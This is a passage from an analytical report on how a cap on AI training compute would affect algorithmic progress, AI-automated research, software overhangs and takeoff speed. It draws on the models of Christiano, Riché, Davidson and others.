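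They found most of the missing factor when they varied the scale. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text in sequence. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to match a weak transformer and 29 times as much to match a better one. Extrapolating this trend to the training runs of 2023 suggests that the switch to transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 350. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling, added a factor of 3.7. Everything else added a factor of 2.6, or 9% a year over 11 years. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had attributed only about a fifth of the total gains to the transformer, though it warned that this could be too low if the design also made it easier to use more compute.

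If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the progress that seemed to come from new ideas came from using two old ones in ever larger training runs, and a cap would immediately end that source of progress. They conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also finds that compute drove most of the progress at the frontier, where it grew nearly 5,000-fold while shared algorithmic progress contributed a factor of 7.5.

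Epoch AI finds scale dependence persuasive but doubts the numbers. The experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and less than 10^17 for the LSTMs, so the result for frontier models is extrapolated over about five orders of magnitude. Scale dependence also doesn't explain why capabilities kept improving in the year before February 2026, when training compute hardly grew. Epoch AI thinks better training data is a more likely cause. Developers now filter their data heavily, generate much of it with other models and pay billions of dollars for material such as reinforcement learning tasks. They could still do all of this under a cap on training runs.

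Algorithmic progress has also continued at a fixed, modest scale. According to Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic improvements cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's pretraining score by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

### The yearly rate and its spread

Estimates of the rate differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, holds the amount of data and the size of the model fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) follows the price of running open models that reach a given score on a science test, and removes the effect of cheaper hardware. At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) asks how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,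 and "catch-up" in its title has nothing to do with the end of a cap.)

| Source | Growth of efficiency per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, size and data fixed | 1.6x | – |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, pretraining | 3x | 1.5x to 64x, after later data |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, prices | 3.2x | 1.5x to 6.8x |
| Whitfill and colleagues, task length | 3.5x | 1.9x to 37x |
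| Epoch AI, all training | 10x | 2x to 50x |
| MIRI, matching existing models | 20x | 2x to 200x |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts algorithmic progress at 2× to 6× per year. MIRI's estimate of 20× is an overall judgement; its data gave 16× or 60×, depending on how it averaged the results for different levels of capability. Those results ranged from about 2× to 30,000×, and a commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* took this as a sign that the method is unreliable. Excluding two models that critics suspected of being inefficient lowered the 60× figure to 44× and left the 16× figure unchanged.

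The high estimates of algorithmic progress are probably the wrong ones to use for predicting the effect of a cap. Smaller models often match larger ones with less compute because they learn from the larger models' output, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI points out that this reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability without raising the highest level that a given amount of compute can reach. Under a cap, nobody would train larger models for smaller ones to learn from. Gains that come only from scale would also end, while better data and new methods would keep coming. A two- or threefold efficiency gain each year seems a reasonable guess for the first years of a cap on single runs, though there is a real chance that it is too low.

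Even if algorithmic efficiency grew only threefold a year, a fixed cap would become less restrictive over time. To keep effective compute constant, a government that began with a cap of 10^26 FLOP would have to lower it to 3.7 × 10^24 after three years, or to 10^23 if growth were tenfold. *The Closing Window* (2026) makes the same point about any threshold meant to prevent dangerous models, and adds that developers could eventually train them on clusters too small to monitor.

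### Would researchers turn to efficiency?

All these rates come from a period when the leading developers could use more compute every year. They therefore had much more incentive to look for methods that work well in enormous runs than for methods that get the most out of a fixed amount of compute. A cap would reverse those incentives. The catalogue paper predicts that researchers short of compute would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for different kinds of innovation.

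Cunningham and colleagues show what is at stake with two simple formulas for capability, in which T is training compute:

capability = A × T

capability = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms always help in the first formula, but in the second they help only as long as there is enough compute to exploit them. Suppose A and T both start at 1, and a three-year cap holds T there while A grows 27-fold. During the cap, capability rises 27-fold under the first formula and not at all under the second. Suppose developers then use 16 times as much compute when the cap ends, as in the earlier estimate of how fast chips accumulate. Capability jumps 16-fold under the first formula. Under the second it jumps 16 × 16 = 256-fold, because the stored-up algorithms and chips come into use together.

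Cunningham and colleagues doubt that progress under a lasting cap would resemble the second formula, which is an extreme case. Researchers would have no reason to develop methods they could neither use nor test. They would work on getting more from small runs, as academic laboratories already do, and the bias towards large scale might prove to be a result of the years of growing compute. Epoch AI is more sceptical, arguing that if powerful methods for small runs were easy to find, somebody would probably have found them. But few people with large research budgets have looked, and the 700-fold improvement on GPT-2's score shows that work on a modest target can produce large gains.

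What researchers work on should depend on how long they expect the cap to last. If the law expires in three years, a company has good reason to keep preparing methods for the huge run it plans to start in the fourth, and to test them as well as the rules allow. If the cap looks permanent, such work is worthless and researchers can only improve efficiency. An indefinite cap would therefore speed up progress in the permitted models more than a short cap with a known end, which would leave more ideas still unused when it expired.

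### Capping single runs and capping all research compute

So far the cap has applied to each training run separately. The catalogue paper is mostly about a stricter kind of cap, which limits the total operations a developer may use in a given period, such as 10^21 FLOP a month, or the amount of hardware it may own. Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run, a company can do as many runs as its chips allow, and all its new chips can go to experiments. Under a limit of 10^21 FLOP a month, it could not train a single modern frontier model, but if it saved its allowance for a year, it would have enough compute for any one of 25 of the 36 innovations.

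In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, a cap on single runs stops training compute C from growing but does not restrict experimental compute E. They cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, so the growth rate of task length would fall to 0.95 / 1.95, or 49%, of its previous value. Moving chips from final training runs to experiments would add little at first, because those runs used only a tenth of research compute. Growth in the total stock of chips matters much more, since experiments can use the additional chips every year.

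A freeze on all research compute works differently. For a rough illustration, let λ = β = 1, and let efficiency and experimental compute both triple each year before the restriction. These values are close to those Cunningham and colleagues use. During the freeze, research adds the same absolute amount of efficiency each year instead of the same percentage:

| Restriction, lasting three years | Efficiency at the end, relative to the start | Growth of efficiency in the next year |
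|---|---|---|
| None | 27x | 3x |
| Cap on single runs | 27x | 3x |
| Freeze on all research compute | 4.3x | 14x |

The last figure assumes that researchers regain all the experimental compute they would have had without the freeze, which would put them back at 72% of the original path after one year. This catch-up is a software overhang, the subject of Riché's model, and it would come on top of any accumulated chips. Real research would recover more slowly, because researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can choose the next. The second row is too favourable to research if many gains depend on scale. The model also leaves out any AI systems that developers might use to do research on chips the restriction leaves idle.

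A freeze on research compute would not stop algorithmic progress as long as people contribute to research. In the variant with human researchers, staff that grew 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's did in the data Whitfill and colleagues use, would still raise efficiency by about 35% a year. If a government wants the slowest possible progress during the restriction, limiting research compute is clearly the stronger measure. But it also leaves more progress to be made when it ends, so it needs to be lifted much more gradually than a cap on single runs.

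## AI research done by AI on the chips a cap leaves free

Until recently, people did nearly all the research behind algorithmic progress. In 2026, AI systems were doing a growing share of it, and they need chips to do it. A cap on training runs leaves developers with plenty of chips, so the cap's effect depends on what the permitted models can do with them.

### The feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues model the loop in two steps: better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models find better algorithms. Working against it is the fact that good ideas get harder to find. To see which force wins, they use elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. If A is algorithmic efficiency and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, progress accelerates by itself, with no extra chips or staff, when:

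elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A > 1

This elasticity combines all the ways better algorithms affect the search for the next ones. If efficiency rises by 10% and the elasticity is 0.8, improvements arrive 8% faster, which is too little to sustain the old percentage growth rate, so the rate falls. With an elasticity of 1.2, they arrive 12% faster and the growth rate rises.

People often call this loop recursive self-improvement, but METR (2026) found the term too confused to use, because some writers apply it to any feedback and others only to fully autonomous progress. Under the condition above, AI might not set off an intelligence explosion even if it did all the research, because ideas could get harder to find faster than the machines improved. The mathematician I. J. Good, by contrast, argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would certainly set one off.

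AI research done by AI uses chips to train models, run experiments and run the AI researchers (inference). A cap on single training runs restricts only the training. The total chip stock limits how many AI researchers can work at once and how many experiments they can try.

### How many copies a training cluster can run

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) it learns from. Running the trained model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. The hardware that trained a model can therefore use it to process about three times as much text as it was trained on, in the time training took.

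A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's, would produce a model with 2 trillion parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens, assuming 20 tokens per parameter. Finishing the run in 100 days would require the equivalent of about 145,000 H100s. Over the next 100 days, the same chips could process 120 trillion tokens, or 14 million a second. Writing text uses chips less efficiently than training does, because each token depends on the one before. If the rate falls to a quarter of that and each copy of the model writes 50 tokens a second, the cluster can run about 70,000 copies continuously. Half of the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could run about 400,000 copies, but that would leave OpenAI no research chips for experiments.

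Under a cap only the chip stock keeps growing. At the growth rates measured earlier (2.5-fold a year for the stock, fivefold for uncapped runs), and with parameters growing roughly with the square root of training compute, the position after three years is:

| Quantity, relative to the start | No cap | Cap on training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Chip stock | 16x | 16x |
| Largest training run | 125x | 1x |
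| Parameters of the largest model | 11x | 1x |
| Copies of that model the stock can run | 1.4x | 16x |
| Training runs of the largest size the stock can do | 1/8 | 16x |

So under the cap, the world has about 11 times as many copies of its best model as it would otherwise have had, but each copy is much weaker than the model the cap prevented. More efficient methods of running models would increase the number of copies with or without the cap.

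### Longer reasoning in place of larger models

Developers could let each copy think for longer instead of running more copies. Davidson allowed that this can replace some training compute, and we can estimate how much from figures given by Cunningham and colleagues. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Ten times the training compute adds about 15 points, and each point is worth as much to research as 16% to 35% more inference compute. A tenfold increase in training compute is therefore worth as much to research as a 9- to 90-fold increase in inference compute.

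At that exchange rate, using 16 times as much inference substitutes for a 4- to 17-fold increase in training compute. The cap in the table prevented a 125-fold increase, so longer reasoning would recover a good part of the lost ability, but far from all of it. The estimate is shaky, since it combines two studies of different tasks and older models, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it out of date. It probably understates the benefit of extra inference for problems whose answers a computer can check, and overstates it for choosing a research direction, where it is hard to identify the best of a hundred proposals.

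### Do experiments limit the loop?

A laboratory with a million AI researchers still has to test their ideas. If it has no more chips for experiments than before, most of those researchers may have little to do. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. In AI research the inputs are cognitive labour L, human or artificial, and experimental compute E:

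R = [a × E^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

R is research effort and a is the weight of compute. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute, for example through more careful experiment design. If σ is below 1, a fixed amount of compute sets a maximum on research effort, however much labour is added.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means once AI can replace human researchers and the hardware stays fixed. In the notation of the previous section, where dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × R^λ, progress becomes explosive under these conditions:

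| Substitution | Condition for explosive progress |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ > β |
| σ equal to 1 | (1 − a) × λ > β |
| σ below 1 | β < 0 |

A negative β would mean that ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu think this is implausible, since a fixed group of human researchers would then have been enough for an explosion. So whether an explosion happens depends almost entirely on whether σ is above or below 1.

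Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily compute can substitute for researchers, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper over that period while researchers did not, and the laboratories shifted strongly towards compute, as expected if the two are good substitutes. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, well above 1. Whitfill and Wu then assumed that research depends on the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning research compute divided by the compute of the largest training run. Those experiments became more expensive because the largest runs grew so quickly, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically no different from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

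Neither number deserves much trust. There were only 27 observations, and the laboratories did not publish how much compute they used for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. The number of experiments is therefore constant in the near-frontier model, although the model is meant to measure the effect of varying it.

### The case against a hard limit

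Studies of the wider economy mostly put σ below 1. In American manufacturing it is about 0.7 for labour and capital, and Epoch AI has argued that at this value an explosion driven by software alone would fizzle out before efficiency rose tenfold. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies by converting each value into a maximum speed, the pace of algorithmic progress with unlimited AI labour and today's compute. It gives compute and labour equal weight. The right-hand column below multiplies each maximum by 16, for the growth of the chip stock over three years:

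| σ | Maximum speed with today's compute | With 16 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2x | 32x |
| 0.71 | 6x | 90x |
| 0.83 | 32x | 510x |
| 0.87 | 102x | 1,600x |
| 1 or more | No maximum | No maximum |

Forethought, a research organisation, considers a maximum below 10 implausible. Unlimited brilliant researchers could run smaller experiments, stop hopeless ones early and improve every part of the software, options that a washing-machine factory lacks. The economic estimates also come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Those estimates cover the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers would also get smarter. The median guess of eight human researchers in a survey was that a laboratory whose whole staff matched its best people would progress six times as fast as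 one staffed by average employees.

Forethought's most useful argument is that the scarce input to research is experiments, not computing operations. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, and that better algorithms don't increase their number because the frontier advances too. But Forethought points out that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow. This is good evidence against a strict limit on progress from too few experiments, but not against a milder one, because laboratories hired far more researchers over the same decade and their work could have made up for the shortage.

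Forethought settles on a σ between about 0.83 and 1, which implies that limited compute would slow an explosion only in its later stages. It gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective compute by five orders of magnitude within a year. In the related paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These estimates are judgements based on a model, and nobody has observed research with nearly that much labour.

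The right-hand column of the table is the important one for a cap. A cap on single runs lets total hardware grow, whereas all sides of the dispute assume it stays fixed. Even someone who believes in a firm limit should therefore expect that limit to rise every year.

### How far automation had gone by late 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* recounts that people at the company used chatbots for short pieces of code from 2023 to 2025, and then agents that write and edit whole files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude models wrote 80% of Anthropic's code by 2026, up from less than 5% before the preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Code output per person had risen eightfold. But code is only one part of research, and lines of code are a poor measure even of that part, since an agent can easily write more lines than a problem needs.

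OpenAI's figures, in a chart reproduced by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), show that its median researcher's daily spending on agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. At that rate, a year of 250 working days would cost $150,000. Spending rose most steeply from late July, which Willison guesses is when employees first got to use the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, demand for AI agents for research depends heavily on how good they are, which suggests that many copies of a model trained under the cap would be a poor replacement for a better one.

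There is also some evidence on research judgement. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions in AI research. Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, against 50% for the Claude models of 2025. IFP describes a project on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement and two human researchers achieved 23%, with five to seven days each. Two people are a very small comparison group, and Anthropic was testing its own product in both cases.

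Independent results are less impressive. Anthropic's employees estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, but technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, and both figures are self-reported. The newest models still fail most complex debugging problems, although they beat people at well-defined optimisation. METR also measured how much agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small open language model, as they spent more money. The agents found improvements cheaply at first but almost none after a few thousand dollars, while human contributors kept finding them at about $2,500 for each 1% of speed. This was a single run, but it suggests that using the chips a cap leaves free for more inference with the same model would soon bring very little.

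It is still disputed whether automation has already sped up AI progress, and IFP says even full automation might only keep the present trend going. One reason to expect a modest gain so far is that people still have to do the work that hasn't been automated. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* guesses that automating 20% of the cognitive work in AI research would make it 1.3 times as fast, and automating 40% would make it 1.8 times as fast. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028, while a simple METR forecast is that AI will do more than 99% of the tasks by 2032.

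### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues use these reports for a rough test in which the product of three numbers must exceed 1. The first is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort, which is 1 because both roughly triple each year. The second is how strongly capability responds to better algorithms, about 6.5 in their units. The third is the effect of capability on research, which must therefore be at least 0.15, meaning that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has to raise research effort by 15%.

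The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported came as models improved by 16 points. That is 9% a point, so the loop falls short, but only narrowly. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for all of training, the threshold drops to about 7%, and 9% is enough. If the true productivity gain was only twofold, the upper end of METR's survey, the increase was about 4% a point and the loop falls short of both thresholds. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the effect to grow as models improve, so a result from the past two years is weak evidence about the next two. METR concludes that it cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

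*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* objects to treating research effort as one quantity, because that implies enough first-year students could do better research than the person who led the work on the first GPT models. The paper separates the share of research tasks AI can do from the amount of work AI does per chip. Both have to improve fast enough. If only the first does, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks. If only the second does, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress.

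With the chip stock fixed, the paper's central estimates are 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for work per chip. A value above 1 is enough to meet either condition. Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations, though the paper warns against reading this figure as a probability. Work per chip is the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. Existing estimates of how fast it improves span a tenfold range, and this rate accounts for more of the uncertainty than everything else in the model combined.

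A cap on training runs would address that weakness. In the central estimate, work per chip grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the chip stock also grows 2.5-fold a year, the supply of AI labour grows more than sixfold. The acceleration would no longer sustain itself, since it would need new chips every year, but it could be just as fast. The model leaves out training and experiments, so it doesn't show whether they would then become the bottleneck.

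An acceleration could also be short. Suppose training depends on two processes that each account for half of its cost, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI cuts the cost of that one to zero, efficiency doubles and then stops rising. AI is probably best at improvements that are easy to check, such as faster low-level code. Code that already runs at half the chip's limit can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect spurts of growth, and think a near-term acceleration is more likely in coding and mathematics than across all kinds of work.

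### When a cap slows the loop, and when it feeds it

A cap slows the loop if laboratories are short of good AI researchers. A three-year cap prevents 125-fold growth in training compute, which at the exchange rate above is worth at least a 100-fold increase in inference. The chips it frees are too few to make up for the weaker models. Even if the share of research compute going to final training runs would otherwise have doubled every year from OpenAI's 10%, reaching 80% after three years, the cap would leave only five times as many chips for research as there would be without it.

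The loss is greatest if the cap comes before AI can do most research tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* attributes 46% of the growth in METR's task lengths to software, so task lengths might double every 285 days under a cap instead of every 131. The paper estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still needs people. Over three years, the share of work that needs people would fall by 97% under the cap and by more than 99.9% without it. Under the paper's most cautious assumption about long tasks, it would fall by 75% with the cap and 95% without it. In that case, a cap would substantially delay the automation of research but not prevent it, provided software kept improving at the old rate. METR's tasks are also tidier than most research, so all these reductions are probably overestimates.

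If the permitted models can already do nearly all the research work, and small experiments are good enough to test their ideas, a cap would barely slow the feedback loop. The models would keep improving algorithms, using a growing stock of chips. Better algorithms would make models of the permitted size more capable, and those models would then do better research. To slow the loop at that stage, a government would have to limit research compute or the use of models for research.

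A cap on single training runs would speed up AI research done by AI if that research is limited by a shortage of near-frontier experiments. After three years, developers could do 16 times as many runs of the largest permitted size as at the start. Without a cap, the number of frontier-size runs they could do would have fallen to an eighth of its starting level. Sceptics of an intelligence explosion who think AI-driven research will stall for lack of large experiments should therefore expect a cap to speed up algorithmic research, at least for models of the permitted size. Capabilities could still improve more slowly overall, because the compute used to train each model would no longer grow.

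The end of the cap could strengthen the loop in any of these cases. If developers immediately did a training run 16 times as large, matching the growth in the chip stock, the new model would have four times as many parameters, and the world's chips could run four times as many copies of it as they could of the old model when the cap began. Without a cap, the number of copies would have grown only 1.4-fold, spread over three years. The new copies could start work at once on any software overhang that had built up. Three years of slower AI research under the cap might therefore be followed by a period of unusually fast research, just as developers were using up their spare chips.

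## Does accelerating now produce a slower takeoff?

If unused chips and ideas can cause a burst of progress later, using them sooner should make that burst smaller. Some people conclude from this that faster AI progress today leads to a slower takeoff.

### Christiano's trade

Paul Christiano worked out the argument in 2023 while defending his earlier work at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Critics said RLHF had brought dangerous systems closer by making AI more useful. Christiano answered that avoiding it would mostly have let potential progress build up for later.

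Suppose something makes AI look a year more advanced today than it otherwise would. Investors then put in money sooner, and more people enter the field. But raising investment, improving chips, training researchers and building products all take time, so they move ahead by less than a year. In Christiano's example, powerful AI arrives half a year sooner. The world therefore spends a year less with AI at today's level and half a year more with AI at more advanced levels.

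Let c be the fraction of the lost time that comes back, and v the value of a later year compared with a year now. The trade is worthwhile if:

c × v > 1

With c = 0.5, later years have to be more than twice as valuable. Christiano guessed that an extra day with very powerful systems would be worth about two days in 2023, and in many cases much more, because researchers could study real failures and governments would pay attention. On his central guesses, accelerating therefore breaks even almost exactly. For one kind of progress, he thought any c from 0 to 0.9 was reasonable, so the required v could be anything from 1.1 upwards.

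His clearest mechanism is that faster spending on hardware ends the ramp-up phase sooner. If AI companies bought every available chip at once, they could train bigger models the next year. The increase after that would have to wait for TSMC to make more chips, and the one after that for new factories.

Christiano thought only some kinds of acceleration had this effect. Speeding up everything by a day brings powerful AI forward by a day, so c must average zero across all inputs. It is positive for neglected kinds of work, which could otherwise expand quickly later. For well-funded kinds it is negative, meaning that a day gained now brings powerful AI forward by more than a day. He estimated that c was above zero for software and AI-specific investment, and well below zero for the quantity and quality of computing hardware. He thought the best case for acceleration was agents built from language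 models. If companies spent billions on larger models and only millions on agents, a little more spending on agents could later produce a sudden jump.

He also did not recommend acceleration. He thought faster progress probably went from beneficial to harmful around the release of GPT-3 in 2020. If someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, the world might have reached 2023's capabilities by 2018, with the easy improvements used up and more safety research done. He made a similar case about training GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, on more, but worse, computers. Further growth would have been very expensive, and AI would already have occupied much of the world's hardware, leaving less to run extra copies. An intelligence explosion might then have been several times slower.

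By 2023 Christiano thought acceleration did more harm than good, though less harm than people assumed. Society had begun to invest heavily in adapting to AI, and developers were already on course for another five orders of magnitude (OOM) of scaling. He said he might change his mind if safety work done in 2023 turned out to matter very little.

### Conjecture's objections and a look at the data

Researchers at Conjecture, a British AI safety company, agreed that acceleration had become harmful, but they thought the change came at about GPT-2. They disputed that others would soon have made the same discoveries anyway. Their example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Users of the text game AI Dungeon knew of it long before the large laboratories adopted it, and Conjecture thought this delay had slowed progress drastically. Christiano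 replied that several people had found the method independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and that it became popular when models were good enough to benefit from it. He estimated that the delay had almost no effect.

Conjecture also argued that removing an overhang is itself a capability advance, and that early advances compound. A discovery that attracts $2 billion of extra investment today, growing by 20% a year, is worth over $12 billion in ten years. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, answered that compounding does not change the length of the delay. If total investment is $10 billion and also grows by 20% a year, the extra $2 billion puts it one year ahead, and it stays one year ahead even as the dollar gap grows.

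Shah's point is correct for a pure exponential, but it doesn't help Christiano much, because a lead that never shrinks means c is 0. Accelerating now slows progress later only if progress also depends on something that the acceleration doesn't speed up. The same distinction separates AI Impacts' two simplified models of a pause. If progress resumes at the old rate after a pause, it should also continue at the old rate after a jump, and c is 0. If progress follows an underlying curve, a jump only brings forward progress that the curve would have produced later, and c is 1. Someone who expects developers to recover half the ground lost under a cap should therefore expect an acceleration of the same input to lose half its lead.

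Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts tried to distinguish two patterns of progress using data on AI and other technologies. In one, progress follows a trend that depends only on time, so a large advance does little to help predict where the technology will be later. In the other, advances of random size arrive at random times, so a large advance brings every later milestone closer. In his preliminary findings, a large advance had no effect on the percentage rate of progress afterwards. This is evidence against Christiano's argument, which requires later progress to slow down.

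But this finding is weak evidence. Korzekwa had a small and probably incomplete dataset, did no rigorous statistics and never published the work. Most of the trends he examined were still exponential, so they could not show what happens when easy improvements run out. He did not test the account he found most plausible, in which researchers draw advances from a limited supply. His best guess was still that Christiano was right. The data also combined advances that had different causes. Christiano's argument is strongest for a company that spends faster than factories can make chips, and an invention that suddenly raises performance is a poor test of that case.

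Conjecture's remaining objection is harder to quantify. Christiano assumed that acceleration moves the field along a fixed path, but Conjecture thought that GPT-2 and GPT-3 had helped determine the path by drawing attention to large general models trained on text. Without them, researchers might have stayed with symbolic systems or with small networks that each solve part of a problem, which Conjecture considered safer. If so, an early advance could do lasting harm even if it saved no time. Conjecture also warned that people who become aware of AI's dangers sometimes respond by building it faster.

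### Riché's model: more spending, faster takeoff

Maxime Riché expected early investment to soften takeoff until he built a model of it. In *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, capability is a sum of three logarithms:

capability = log(investment) + log(hardware efficiency) + log(software efficiency)

Investment is the money spent on a training run, hardware efficiency is FLOP per dollar, and software efficiency is capability per FLOP. Takeoff begins when the total reaches 36, which corresponds to Davidson's best guess of 10^36 FLOP. Riché measures takeoff speed by the fastest growth of capability after that point, not by the total length of takeoff.

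Each of the three inputs has an overhang, a fixed amount of improvement still available. Before takeoff, the world uses up about 3.7% of each remaining overhang per year. During takeoff, this happens a hundred times as fast, adjusted for how long each kind of improvement takes. The software overhang is the largest. Developers also use it up the fastest, because they can install a better algorithm without building anything.

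Because the threshold is fixed, developers cannot reduce all three overhangs at once. If higher spending contributes one more OOM, takeoff begins when hardware and software together have contributed one OOM less. More of the software overhang is then left when AI becomes able to exploit it. When Riché tripled how fast developers use up the investment overhang before takeoff, this effect raised the peak speed from 25.5 to 28 OOM a year.

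The increase is much larger when Riché also accounts for training compute growing faster than the compute needed to run a model. A hundred times the investment trains a model ten times as large on ten times as much data, so the training cluster can then run ten times as many copies. Riché assumes that a hundred times as many copies do only ten times as much research, because they are clones. Research speed therefore rises with the fourth root of investment. With this included, tripling the rate raises the peak from 24 to 52 OOM a year.

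At 52 orders of magnitude a year, capability grows tenfold every week, and at 24 it does so about every 15 days. Riché warns that only the relative change between these rates is meaningful. The larger software overhang alone adds about 10%, and the number of copies accounts for the remaining factor of roughly two. Because that effect scales with the fourth root of investment, it takes about 16 times as much investment at the start of takeoff.

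If takeoff is far off, investment would have reached its maximum by then anyway, so early spending only gives researchers more time with stronger models. The speed-up occurs when takeoff begins before that maximum. Pausing software work also raises the peak speed in the model, because it too saves software improvements for takeoff.

Riché's remedy is to improve software, especially in ways that make a model more capable but more expensive to run. His example is having ten very expensive AI researchers in 2029 instead of 10,000 cheap ones all arriving in 2030. This agrees with Christiano's view of agents, although the two disagree about investment.

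Davidson thought the model underestimated the benefits of spending more now. Riché treats the size of the investment overhang as fixed, but training runs are limited by the world's supply of AI chips, and spending on those chips was doubling every couple of years. If the largest training run grows quickly, the chip supply has less time to grow before takeoff. Riché found the point interesting and said he would see whether he could easily correct the model.

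### Which assumption produces the disagreement?

We can test this with the earlier worked example for caps, using its low requirement, with takeoff between 2 and 5 OOM above today's effective compute. We assume the largest run's share of the world's chips rises three times as fast, with no change in chip production or algorithms.

| At the start of takeoff | Share rises at the normal pace | Share rises three times as fast |
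|---|---|---|
| Years from today | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Training compute, relative to today | 15x | 30x |
| Algorithmic efficiency, relative to today | 6.5x | 3.3x |
| Chip stock, relative to today | 4.1x | 2.4x |
| Copies the training cluster can run | 1 | 1.4 |
| Copies all the world's chips can run | 1 | 0.4 |

The last two rows are relative to the normal pace. Riché is right that faster spending leaves more software improvements undiscovered, here a factor of two, or 0.3 OOM. Davidson is right that it leaves fewer chips in the world when takeoff begins. Whether the number of copies rises or falls depends on which chips we count. The training cluster can run more copies because a larger training run needs a larger cluster, but the world's total stock of chips can run fewer because each copy is larger and an earlier takeoff means a smaller stock.

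Suppose 5 OOM of software improvements remain at the start of takeoff under the normal pace. Faster spending raises that by 6%, to 5.3 OOM. Under Riché's square-root rule for research, software progress at the start of takeoff is then 26% faster if the AI researchers run only on the training cluster, but 31% slower if they run on all chips. The all-chips figure is still 11% slower if we ignore Davidson's point and assume the same chip stock in both cases. So the direction of the result depends on which chips run the AI researchers, and the growth of the chip stock makes the difference larger.

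Counting only the training cluster seems too narrow in 2026. OpenAI's final training runs used about a tenth of its research compute in 2024, so it had many more chips available to run a model than it had used to train it. Counting every chip in the world is too broad, since most of them belong to other companies or serve customers. A developer's own research chips are probably the best measure over the first few months, and on that measure a larger model also means fewer copies. Riché thought he might have greatly overestimated the asymmetry, partly because developers were learning to use more compute for each answer.

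He did find some support in Davidson's full model, where faster growth in spending also raised the peak speed of takeoff. But the settings he changed control the share of world output spent on computing hardware. Raising them pays for both more chips and larger training runs, which affect takeoff differently.

### Existing chips, new chips and better algorithms

To separate the kinds of acceleration, the table below uses the same example but speeds up one input at a time. It leaves out any help from AI in research. Under the high requirement, takeoff is again between 7 and 10 OOM above today's level.

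| What speeds up | Takeoff with low requirement | Length | Takeoff with high requirement | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.7 to 4.2 | 2.5 years | 6.5 to 10.1 | 3.6 years |
| Use of existing chips: share rises three times as fast | 1.1 to 4.2 | 3.1 years | 6.5 to 10.1 | 3.6 years |
| Chip production: stock grows 3.6-fold a year instead of 2.3-fold | 1.4 to 3.6 | 2.2 years | 5.3 to 8.2 | 2.9 years |
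| Algorithms: a year's progress at once, later progress unchanged | 1.3 to 3.8 | 2.5 years | 6.0 to 9.5 | 3.6 years |

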